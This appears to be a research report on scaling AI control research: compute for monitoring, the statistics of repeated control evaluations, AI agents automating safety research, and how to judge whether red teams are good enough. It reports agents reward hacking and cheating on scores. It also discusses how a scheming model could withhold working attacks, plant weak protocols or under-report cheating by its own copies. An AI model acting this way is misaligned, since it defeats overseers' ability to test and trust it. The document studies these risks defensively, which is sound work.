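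The safety category therefore includes monitoring, but it's unclear how much of the computing power monitoring received. Neither summary lists anything else in the category. The category might also cover the extra alignment training and wider evaluations that OpenAI described in August.

If monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, 5% to 10% of OpenAI's computing power would be enough to monitor work that uses 25% to 50% of it. Chen also said that OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, so monitoring alone could plausibly account for the whole shift. Control research would then have gained some useful records but no computing power for experiments. But if the monitored work used only 10% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take 2%, leaving 3% to 8% for other safety work.

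Chen said how much the computing power for safety work changed, but the total depends on how much it had before. The change may also be temporary. OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models a few days before the interview appeared, and it might want the chips back when training resumes.

Extra chips don't help an experiment until there is a safe place to run it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, although OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Control evaluations often need a strong model to use tools in a realistic environment, so a restriction like this is likely to stop them too.

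### Training models for research

Researchers may need to train a model to attack a protocol, or train a monitor to recognise sabotage. Training can use far more computing power than testing, and a shortage of chips can hold back a whole team.

This seems to have happened to OpenAI's former superalignment team, which studied how to align systems much more capable than people. In 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise and turned down the team's requests. The team still published experiments on whether a weaker model could control a stronger one, but a source told Fortune that the lack of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas. This is one person's account of an alignment team, so it is weak evidence about control, but it suggests that extra chips can help immediately if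 experienced researchers already have experiments waiting to run.

More computing power would probably benefit control research most directly by improving simulated attackers. A model can learn to attack from its successes, but these are rare against a good protocol. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts produce about ten successes, and 100,000 produce about 100. More computing power helps by allowing more attempts, provided that someone has worked out how to score them and checks that the model isn't exploiting a fault in the scoring.

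Serial work limits how much extra chips can speed up a project, just as it limits extra staff. If a project has five rounds, each with a week of training and a week in which researchers study the results, even unlimited computing power could at most halve its length. Researchers could train several versions at once and perhaps need fewer rounds, but they would have more results to study in each round.

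### What repeated tests buy

Computing power is most obviously useful for running the same test many times. The limits given earlier for 300 and 3,000 clean runs come from a short calculation. Suppose a protocol stops the red team's attack in every one of *n* independent runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, researchers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

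(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the approximation is good when *p* is small. The result is called a 95% upper limit because, if the true failure rate were any higher, we would see no failures less than 5% of the time.

At an assumed price of $5 a run, the costs are as follows.

| Failure rate the tests support | Clean runs needed | Cost |
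|---|---:|---:|
| Below 1% | 300 | $1,500 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | $150,000 |

Almost any research group could afford the first row, and the last would be a minor expense for a large company. Long tasks could cost much more than $5, and a company's own monitoring can add to the price. OpenAI's rule covers evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, so a 20% overhead would raise the cost of the $5 run to $6 and the cost of the 30,000 runs to $180,000.

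Whether the extra precision is worth the computing power depends on how many attempts a misaligned model would get. If a company runs one copy and would shut it down after a failed attack, a 1% failure rate means a 1% chance of disaster. If 100 copies attack independently before anyone can react, the same failure rate means a chance of about 63% that at least one succeeds. A failure rate of 0.01% would reduce that chance to about 1%.

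These figures assume that the protocol never fails in the tests. After one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a claim of "below 1%" needs about 475 runs instead of 300. If the blue team then repairs the protocol, it has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different protocol.

Researchers also need repeated runs to compare protocols. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 10% and 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 430 runs of each protocol, which cost $4,300 in total. For rates of 5% and 4%, they need about 6,700 runs of each, which cost $67,000 in total. More computing power therefore lets a team distinguish smaller improvements from chance.

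### Why new settings can be worth more than repeats

The 3/*n* rule requires independent runs, and runs in the same setting usually aren't independent because they share the same files, ordinary tasks and simulated harm. A monitor with a blind spot that matters in one setting will probably miss the sabotage there repeatedly, while a setting that makes sabotage easy to see will let the monitor catch it nearly every time. The hundredth run in either setting therefore adds little to what researchers learned from the first ten.

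Statisticians have the same problem when they survey people in clusters, such as villages or schools, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number in each setting, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same setting. If *r* is 0, runs in one setting are no more alike than runs in different settings. If *r* is 1, every run in a setting gives the same result, so repeat runs add no information.

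If researchers do 100 runs in each of 100 settings, and runs in the same setting have a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 10,000/20.8, or about 480, independent ones. If the researchers wrongly treated all 10,000 as independent, seeing no failures would seem to support a failure rate below 0.03%. With 480 effective runs, the limit is roughly 0.6%, about 20 times as high.

| Settings | Runs in each | Computing cost | Effective runs | Upper limit with no failures |
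|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | $5,000 | 357 | 0.84% |
| 100 | 100 | $50,000 | 481 | 0.62% |
| 100 | 1,000 | $500,000 | 498 | 0.60% |
| 200 | 50 | $50,000 | 926 | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | $50,000 | 3,571 | 0.08% |

Increasing the number of runs in each of the 100 settings from 100 to 1,000 costs another $450,000 and adds the equivalent of 17 independent runs. No number of repeats can make 100 settings equivalent to more than 500 independent runs, which is the number of settings divided by *r*. Spreading the original 10,000 runs over 1,000 settings instead of 100 makes them equivalent to more than seven times as many independent runs, with no extra computing cost.

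If all 30,000 runs in the $150,000 test take place in one setting, they are still good evidence about that setting, but they provide only about as much evidence about similar settings as five independent runs would.

New settings need people to design them, and that is expensive. In the invented programme of 50 settings, each took two person-months to build. If a person-month costs $20,000, one setting costs as much as 8,000 runs. Survey designers have a formula for balancing the two costs. If a setting costs *C* and a run costs *c*, a fixed budget buys the most information with about

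m = √((C/c) × (1 − r)/r)

runs in each setting. With *C* at $40,000, *c* at $5 and *r* at 0.2, this comes to about 180. A team that has done only 20 runs in each setting should do more, while a team that has done 1,000 would have learned more by building extra settings. If a shared template reduced the cost of a setting to $4,000, the best number of repeats would fall to about 57. The calculation leaves out the three days of senior time that each setting also needed, which a company may be unable to buy at any price during a surge.

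The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values could be very different. Researchers can't calculate *r* from a record with no failures, because every run has the same result. They would have to estimate it from weaker protocols that sometimes fail, or from the monitor's suspicion score for each run.

For a large AI company, the shortage of people matters far more than the price of a run. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing power could move 5% of it, or $500 million, to safety. With 1% of that $500 million, it could pay for a million runs, enough for 100 in each of 10,000 settings. At two person-months per setting, the work would occupy more than 1,600 people for a year.

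### Errors that more runs leave in place

Repeated runs reduce sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance. They don't correct for a red team that missed the best attack, or for test settings that differ from real use.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its red team missed an attack that would work half the time. This adds five percentage points to the chance that an attack succeeds. After 300 clean runs, a cautious company would plan for a failure rate of about 6%, with up to 1% from the attacks it tested and 5% from the one it may have missed. After 30,000 clean runs, it would still plan for about 5%. The additional runs cost $148,500, enough to pay a skilled red-teamer for about seven months at $20,000 a month. If that work halved the chance of a missed attack, it would lower the planned failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with about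 one point from the extra runs.

Running the existing tests more times also won't reveal how often the protocol fails in settings they don't represent. If a fifth of a model's real work involves software unlike anything in the tests, and the protocol fails 10% of the time on that work, the overall failure rate is at least 2%.

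## How much of the research AI systems can do themselves

Extra test runs are worthwhile only while someone keeps supplying new attacks and settings, which takes skilled labour. A company might get some of that labour from its AI systems, which could act as the red team, search for better protocols, and build the settings for testing them. AI companies already give research work to AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own.

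Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents beat experienced safety researchers in the study that gave them a score to improve. In the other study, they had to judge their own progress, and experts rejected both papers they wrote.

### Why agents need a good score

Agents do best when a program can tell them quickly and accurately whether their latest attempt improved on the previous one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is deciding what tests on today's models imply about a more advanced one.

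The time it takes to score each attempt limits how many ideas the agents can try. Five agents that need an hour per attempt can make 240 attempts in two days, but they could make only five if each attempt meant watching a model work for two days.

Inaccurate test scores do more harm as the search for control protocols gets faster. Suppose agents propose 150 protocols, all of which fail 10% of the time, and test each in 30 runs. Each protocol would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30 runs, so about six would appear never to fail. Researchers can correct this kind of error by testing those six again. At $5 a run, 300 new runs for each would cost $9,000.

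Retesting doesn't help if the scoring program has a fault. If one protocol in 200 gets a perfect score because of the fault, a team that tries ten protocols at random has about a 5% chance of finding one. The chance is about 53% with 150 protocols and about 99% with 1,000. Agents that can see their scores will probably find the fault sooner, because they will return to whatever worked.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described nine AI agents working on how a strong model can learn from a weaker model's unreliable answers. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

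On two other sets of data, however, the agents raised the score through shortcuts that had nothing to do with the problem. Limiting their submissions stopped this only when they were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the best methods on a production model. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspect they applied the method badly. They conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

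A faulty score can also mislead people about how capable the agents are. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400) when it left those attempts out. METR considers none of the three reliable. Depending on how cheating is scored, a manager planning a surge could conclude that the model can do a day and a half of work by itself or nearly seven weeks.

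### Ten alignment failures with public tests

The most thorough test of automated safety research so far is Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covers ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, seeking power, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. This is alignment research, but the method would suit any safety problem that has a good measure of success.

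The agents had to retrain a small open model so that it showed a given failure less often. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

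closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. The program then took the geometric mean of the results from three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The agents therefore couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

Chen and colleagues took other precautions against a misleading score. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts before each run. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about one further benchmark for each failure, which the researchers kept back to check whether the improvement was real.

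Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on the benchmark the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The quality of the result depended on people assembling several good tests beforehand.

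For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

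Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't see results and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and got a score after every one. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high, for the same reason that some of the 150 bad protocols looked perfect.

In the deception results, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so most of the difference between 85% and 20% comes from comparing the best method from each agent search with the average human idea. A fairer test would give people the same number of scored attempts as the agents, which would be expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while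 an agent costs about $4 an hour to run.

They also tested whether the agents needed human direction by starting 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The results were similar, so a company may not need a senior researcher to tell agents what to try on a problem like this. However, people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. The evidence on direction is also mixed, because the agents in the April study made faster progress when each began with a different approach.

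A smaller experiment came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Trained on that data, the early version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Both figures cover only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

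The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", is more accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to score, and that no benchmark exists for new or very rare failures. They also expect some dangerous failures to appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow. Alignment research could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

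### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model that works on tables receives a different kind of data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to rented chips. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

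The authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

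The agents failed at the kind of decisions that a control programme leaves to its senior staff. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. An automated reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

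Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The agent failed in much the same way, although this time it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI system's work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this. The researchers don't think more time would have changed the outcome, since the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning.

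The results are compatible with Anthropic's. Chen and colleagues decided in advance what to measure and which methods to disqualify, while Kirgis and colleagues left those decisions to the agents. But the agents also used different software and had to meet different standards. Beating a one-day idea on a benchmark is easier than writing a paper that a top conference would accept.

### How often agents need help at OpenAI

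Everyday work in an AI company lies between these two experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Even so, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

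The figure leaves out tasks that failed or had an uncertain outcome. An AI system also judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI's figure counts a one-line correction the same as a complete change of plan, so it doesn't show how much human time the interventions took.

People may need to spend only a little time helping AI agents do research. Suppose agents complete 100 six-hour tasks, and 60 of them need one 20-minute intervention. People then spend 20 hours to get 600 hours of work, which is well worth it if any engineer can intervene. If each intervention needs one of two senior researchers, it takes an average of 10 hours from each of them while the whole programme waits for their help. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning still makes up very little of what its agents produce.

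### Automating the red team and the search for safeguards

Results on both tasks can be scored. A program can often check whether an attack succeeded, and control evaluations already score protocols on safety and useful work. Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could use such scores to search for stronger control protocols, though they haven't tried this yet.

A good score is stronger evidence in red-teaming than in the search for protocols. When agents report an attack that works, people can repeat it to confirm the weakness, and a false report wastes only some of their time. A protocol that stopped every attack is harder to judge, because the result depends on which attacks were used. A search against one fixed red team will favour protocols that happen to exploit that team's weaknesses, and this bias grows with the number of protocols the agents try.

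Red-teaming is therefore probably the safer task to automate first. Researchers who automate the search for protocols should test the ones it selects with a red team that had no part in the search, although it is hard to judge whether that team is good enough.

Red-teaming also requires more judgement than it appears to. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what a model did and how to present the results. A test in which agents made 10,000 attempts to cause a harm could look very thorough even if that harm matters little.

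### When the assistant is the model under test

A company will usually want its most capable model to do this research, but that is often the model whose safeguards need testing. If the model were scheming, it could leave out the attacks it expected to work, or propose a protocol with a weakness it could use later. If it reported finding no successful attacks, the company could not tell from the report whether that was true. The company could use a weaker, trusted model instead, but that model would probably miss attacks that the stronger one could find.

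These roles overlapped even in Anthropic's study. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code and reviewed the records for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them the agent had only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 caught in copies of itself, and a model that wanted to protect its copies could have reported less.

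Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. METR was similarly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

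Using many agents could make the problem worse. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

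A possibly scheming model can still help with red-teaming, because people can check any attack it reports. But the company can't treat a lack of reported attacks as evidence of safety.

### More results for people to review

Agents can produce more than people have time to read. Anthropic's agents wrote a short paper on every method they tried. Reading all 1,601 papers at half an hour each would take one person about 100 working days. Chen and colleagues could concentrate on the few methods with the best scores, but without a reliable score, somebody would have to read far more of the papers.

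By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of their own. If each day of agent work takes an hour to check, checking would take 3.1 hours of a researcher's eight-hour day. With eight days of agent work, it would take the whole day. Bowkis and colleagues expect people under this kind of pressure to review too quickly and miss more mistakes.

They also expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than those in human research, even if the agents aren't scheming. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be those people don't notice. Agents that share a model may also make the same mistake in many reports. By the formula for repeated runs, 100 reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as two independent reports.

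AI systems can give limited help with reviewing papers. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints. The experts rejected both papers, so the study doesn't show whether the automated reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Speeding up ordinary experiments

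People who favour automation can accept most of these criticisms. They reply that agents can be useful without choosing research questions or judging results. Much of today's safety research is ordinary machine learning experiments, and limited models can already write the code, run the tests and fix what breaks.

There is evidence that AI systems can do the engineering part of research. Even the agents whose papers failed completed all the engineering. At OpenAI, each researcher who runs experiments now runs more of them, although the company also has much more computing power than in 2025. Several of its teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. Control research should benefit more than most safety research because so much of its labour goes into building and running tests.

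Whether this shortens a project depends on how much senior staff time it takes. If agents did 90% of the 100 person-months of building in the invented programme of 50 test settings, two engineers could finish the rest in five months, but the senior decisions would still take seven and a half months. The company would finish no sooner than with 14 engineers and no agents, though it would need 12 fewer engineers. That saving is large in ordinary times but smaller in a surge, when the company may have engineers to spare. If agents also prepared the evidence well enough to save one senior day per setting, the programme would take five months. If their work instead needed an extra day of senior checking per setting, the programme would take ten months.

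## How to tell whether a red team is good enough

When a red team fails to break a control protocol, researchers usually want to conclude that a misaligned AI system would fail too. They need two premises for this:

1. The protocol withstood this red team.
2. The red team was at least as good at defeating the protocol as the AI system would be.

The test records settle the first premise, so most of the doubt is about the second. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, want the red team to be more capable than the system, but say they know of no reliable way to show that it is. They think the red team may be more capable for now. It can learn from a failed attack and try again, whereas staff would probably catch a real system after its first failure. The red team can also read security procedures that the system never sees, look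 things up and get help from trusted models.

A company can give its red team most of these advantages in an afternoon. Google DeepMind recommends doing so in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example by telling the team exactly how the safeguards work or letting it attack a weakened version of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also asks for at least as much access and information as the adversary would have. Both recommendations are about people who misuse a model. When the adversary is a capable AI system, the red team also needs skill, which a company can't simply give it.

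Hiring more people helps a red team find only some weaknesses. If each member has an independent 5% chance of noticing a weakness, a team of 40 has an 87% chance of finding it. If noticing it takes knowledge that none of the 40 has, the team has no chance of finding it, and adding another 40 people with the same training wouldn't help.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how far a clean result, in which the red team finds nothing, should change anyone's mind. Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, writes about testing whether a model is safe, but the calculation also works for a protocol. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the red team breaks an unsound protocol, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports a break in a sound one. After a clean result, the odds that the protocol is unsound should be multiplied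 by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

The table starts from a 50% chance that the protocol is unsound. All the rates are invented, and those in the first and third rows are Kaur's illustrations.

| Red team | Breaks an unsound protocol | Reports a break in a sound one | Chance the protocol is unsound after a clean result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak | 20% | 5% | 46% |
| Counts trivial faults as breaks | 90% | 85% | 40% |

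A clean result from the weak team is little evidence that a protocol is sound, because that team would probably have found nothing even if it weren't. The team in the third row succeeds against unsound protocols as often as the skilled team, but it reports breaks in nearly every protocol, so its clean results are mostly luck. A red team's success rate is therefore a poor measure of its quality. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of safety.

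Kaur also warns against counting attempts as separate trials. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the last, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start without knowing what the first person learned.

### Why red teams fall short

The simplest reason a red team misses a weakness is lack of time. Suppose a weakness takes a team 60 hours to find on average, and the team is equally likely to find it in any hour. A team with 20 hours has a 28% chance of finding it, and a team with 180 hours has a 95% chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources. It adds that the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all significantly change the result.

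Another common problem is that the team doesn't know the setting well enough. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that security testers need colleagues with AI expertise. Ordinary software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, but some AI failures appear only in rare situations, and testers often don't know how to look for them. Product engineers who move to red-teaming in a surge would know the company's software but might not know how to look for these failures either.

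A red team can also share the designers' assumptions. If the people who built a monitor never imagined a certain kind of sabotage, colleagues who trained with them may not imagine it either. Google DeepMind therefore recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who develop the safeguards, by using either another internal group or outside partners.

An experiment from the 1980s suggests that separation may not be enough. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. They ran the 27 programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the same cases. If the failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure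 rates would have produced only about 126 such cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities failed on the same cases. One explanation Knight and Leveson give is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Their experiment concerned a small program and people who made mistakes, whereas a red team looks for mistakes. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that two teams working separately will miss different things.

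Bad incentives can weaken even an able and independent team. A serious flaw can delay a release, and Balesni and colleagues point out that a red team that wants the release to go ahead has a reason not to look too hard. Paying for every flaw creates a different problem. According to *STAR* (2024), red teams with open-ended instructions tend to focus on familiar or easy weaknesses, and rewarding easily identified harms can make this worse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed criteria for assessing red-teaming, which has raised concerns that some of it is mainly for show.

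### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate how many animals live in a forest by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults their inspectors have missed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes and tests the method.

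Suppose two red teams separately attack the same version of a protocol. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists, so together they have found 16 different flaws. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 20:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and *m* is the number both found. By this estimate, about four flaws remain.

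With numbers this small, the estimate changes a lot if a single flaw moves on or off the shared list. With seven shared flaws, the estimated total would be about 17, leaving two still to find, while with five it would be 24, leaving seven. Somebody therefore has to judge carefully whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. The blue team also has to wait until both red teams have finished before repairing anything.

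The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one team's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other team finds it. But teams that think alike find the same obvious flaws and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose a protocol has 12 obvious flaws and 30 obscure ones, and each team has a two-thirds chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 11 flaws, including between five and six that both teams find. The formula then gives a total of about 21, when there are 42. Flaws that neither team would think to look for wouldn't affect the estimate.

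Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on inspections by NASA software professionals of documents with known defects. Its estimates of the number of defects were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, were typically off by 5% to 16%. The researchers consider low estimates more harmful than high ones because low estimates encourage people to stop looking too soon.

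A company that wants a usable estimate should therefore probably pay for at least four red teams, which is a lot of skilled labour for one protocol. It should treat that estimate as closer to a minimum than a best guess. A surge might make the method more practical by supplying more testers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to bug reports from large crowds, treating each batch as another catch.

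### Other checks and what they cost

A company can also test a red team by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 report by Mills. If a team finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, it has apparently found about 80% of the real flaws too, so there should be about 15 in total. However, it is hard to plant flaws that resemble natural ones, and a later critic argued that planted flaws are much easier to find. If the team found only 40% of the real flaws, there would be 30 of them.

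A company can also use planted flaws to estimate *q*₁ in Kaur's formula, since the only way to estimate it is to test the red team on a case where the company knows the answer. Kaur says AI companies routinely build suitable test cases but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed on them.

A company can also track how many flaws the team finds over time. If successive blocks of 100 hours produce eight flaws, then four, two and one, the trend suggests that the team will find only about one more, however long it continues. But the team may just be running out of ideas. The company would learn this if a new team immediately found six more flaws.

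An outside team helps here because it starts fresh and has less reason to please the company. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports broad support for large outside red-teaming programmes but few attempts to run them. But outsiders know the setting least well, so the company's own experts have to spend time explaining it.

The best evidence on incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading within the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They told these auditors that each reading had a 20% chance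 of being independently checked, and in the second year they tied pay to accuracy.

These changes made false passes 80% less likely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The same auditors reported more truthfully at these plants than at the ordinary ones they were also auditing. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, but it strongly suggests that better incentives can improve testing without better testers. Red-teaming is harder to check than pollution, because a second team may also miss a flaw that the first one missed.

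Balesni and colleagues suggest paying red teams more for finding bigger flaws and making sure their members don't hold shares in the company. They also propose having a judge decide whether a suggested attack is fair, whether a weakness matters and whether the evidence is good enough. They acknowledge that nobody has tried this process extensively. The judge would have to be one of the senior researchers who are already short of time.

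| Check | Scarce expertise it needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing several teams | A skilled team for every comparison, and someone to match up their reports |
| Planted flaws | A senior researcher to design realistic flaws for each kind of setting |
| Flaws found per hour | Very little beyond accurate records |
| An outside team | Skilled outsiders, and company experts to explain the setting |
| Rewards with repeat checks | A judge to rate each flaw, and a second team for some of the tests |

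If a company with a programme of 50 test settings repeated a fifth of its tests, as in Gujarat, it would need ten extra red-team campaigns. At 20 person-days each, these would take 200 days of skilled work, more than the 150 senior days the invented programme needed for all its other decisions. The company could probably use less senior people for much of this work, but only if it knew they were good enough.

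### More teams in a surge

A surge could help by adding teams that look for different things. Suppose a protocol has one weakness, which is equally likely to be in network security, in the monitor or in the training data. Each team has a 60% chance of finding the weakness if it is in that team's speciality and a 5% chance if it is elsewhere. Three teams of network specialists would together have about a 41% chance of finding it, while one team from each speciality would have about a 64% chance. Both options use the same amount of labour, so a company should give variety priority over numbers when it recruits.

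The danger is that a surge produces many weak tests that look reassuring together. By Kaur's formula, clean results from 13 of the weak teams in the earlier table provide as much evidence as one clean result from the skilled team. This assumes that the 13 teams' failures are unrelated. If they all took the same short course and have the same blind spots, their 13 reports may provide little more evidence than one of them. A manager or regulator who sees them listed in a safety case could still easily find them more convincing than a single report from experts.

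Weak red teams are more useful for finding flaws than for showing that none exist. A flaw is just as serious when a beginner finds it, so the blue team can repair it without knowing how skilled the finder is. A company could therefore start acting in the first week on every flaw its new teams confirm, but give no weight to their failure to find flaws until they have shown what they can find.

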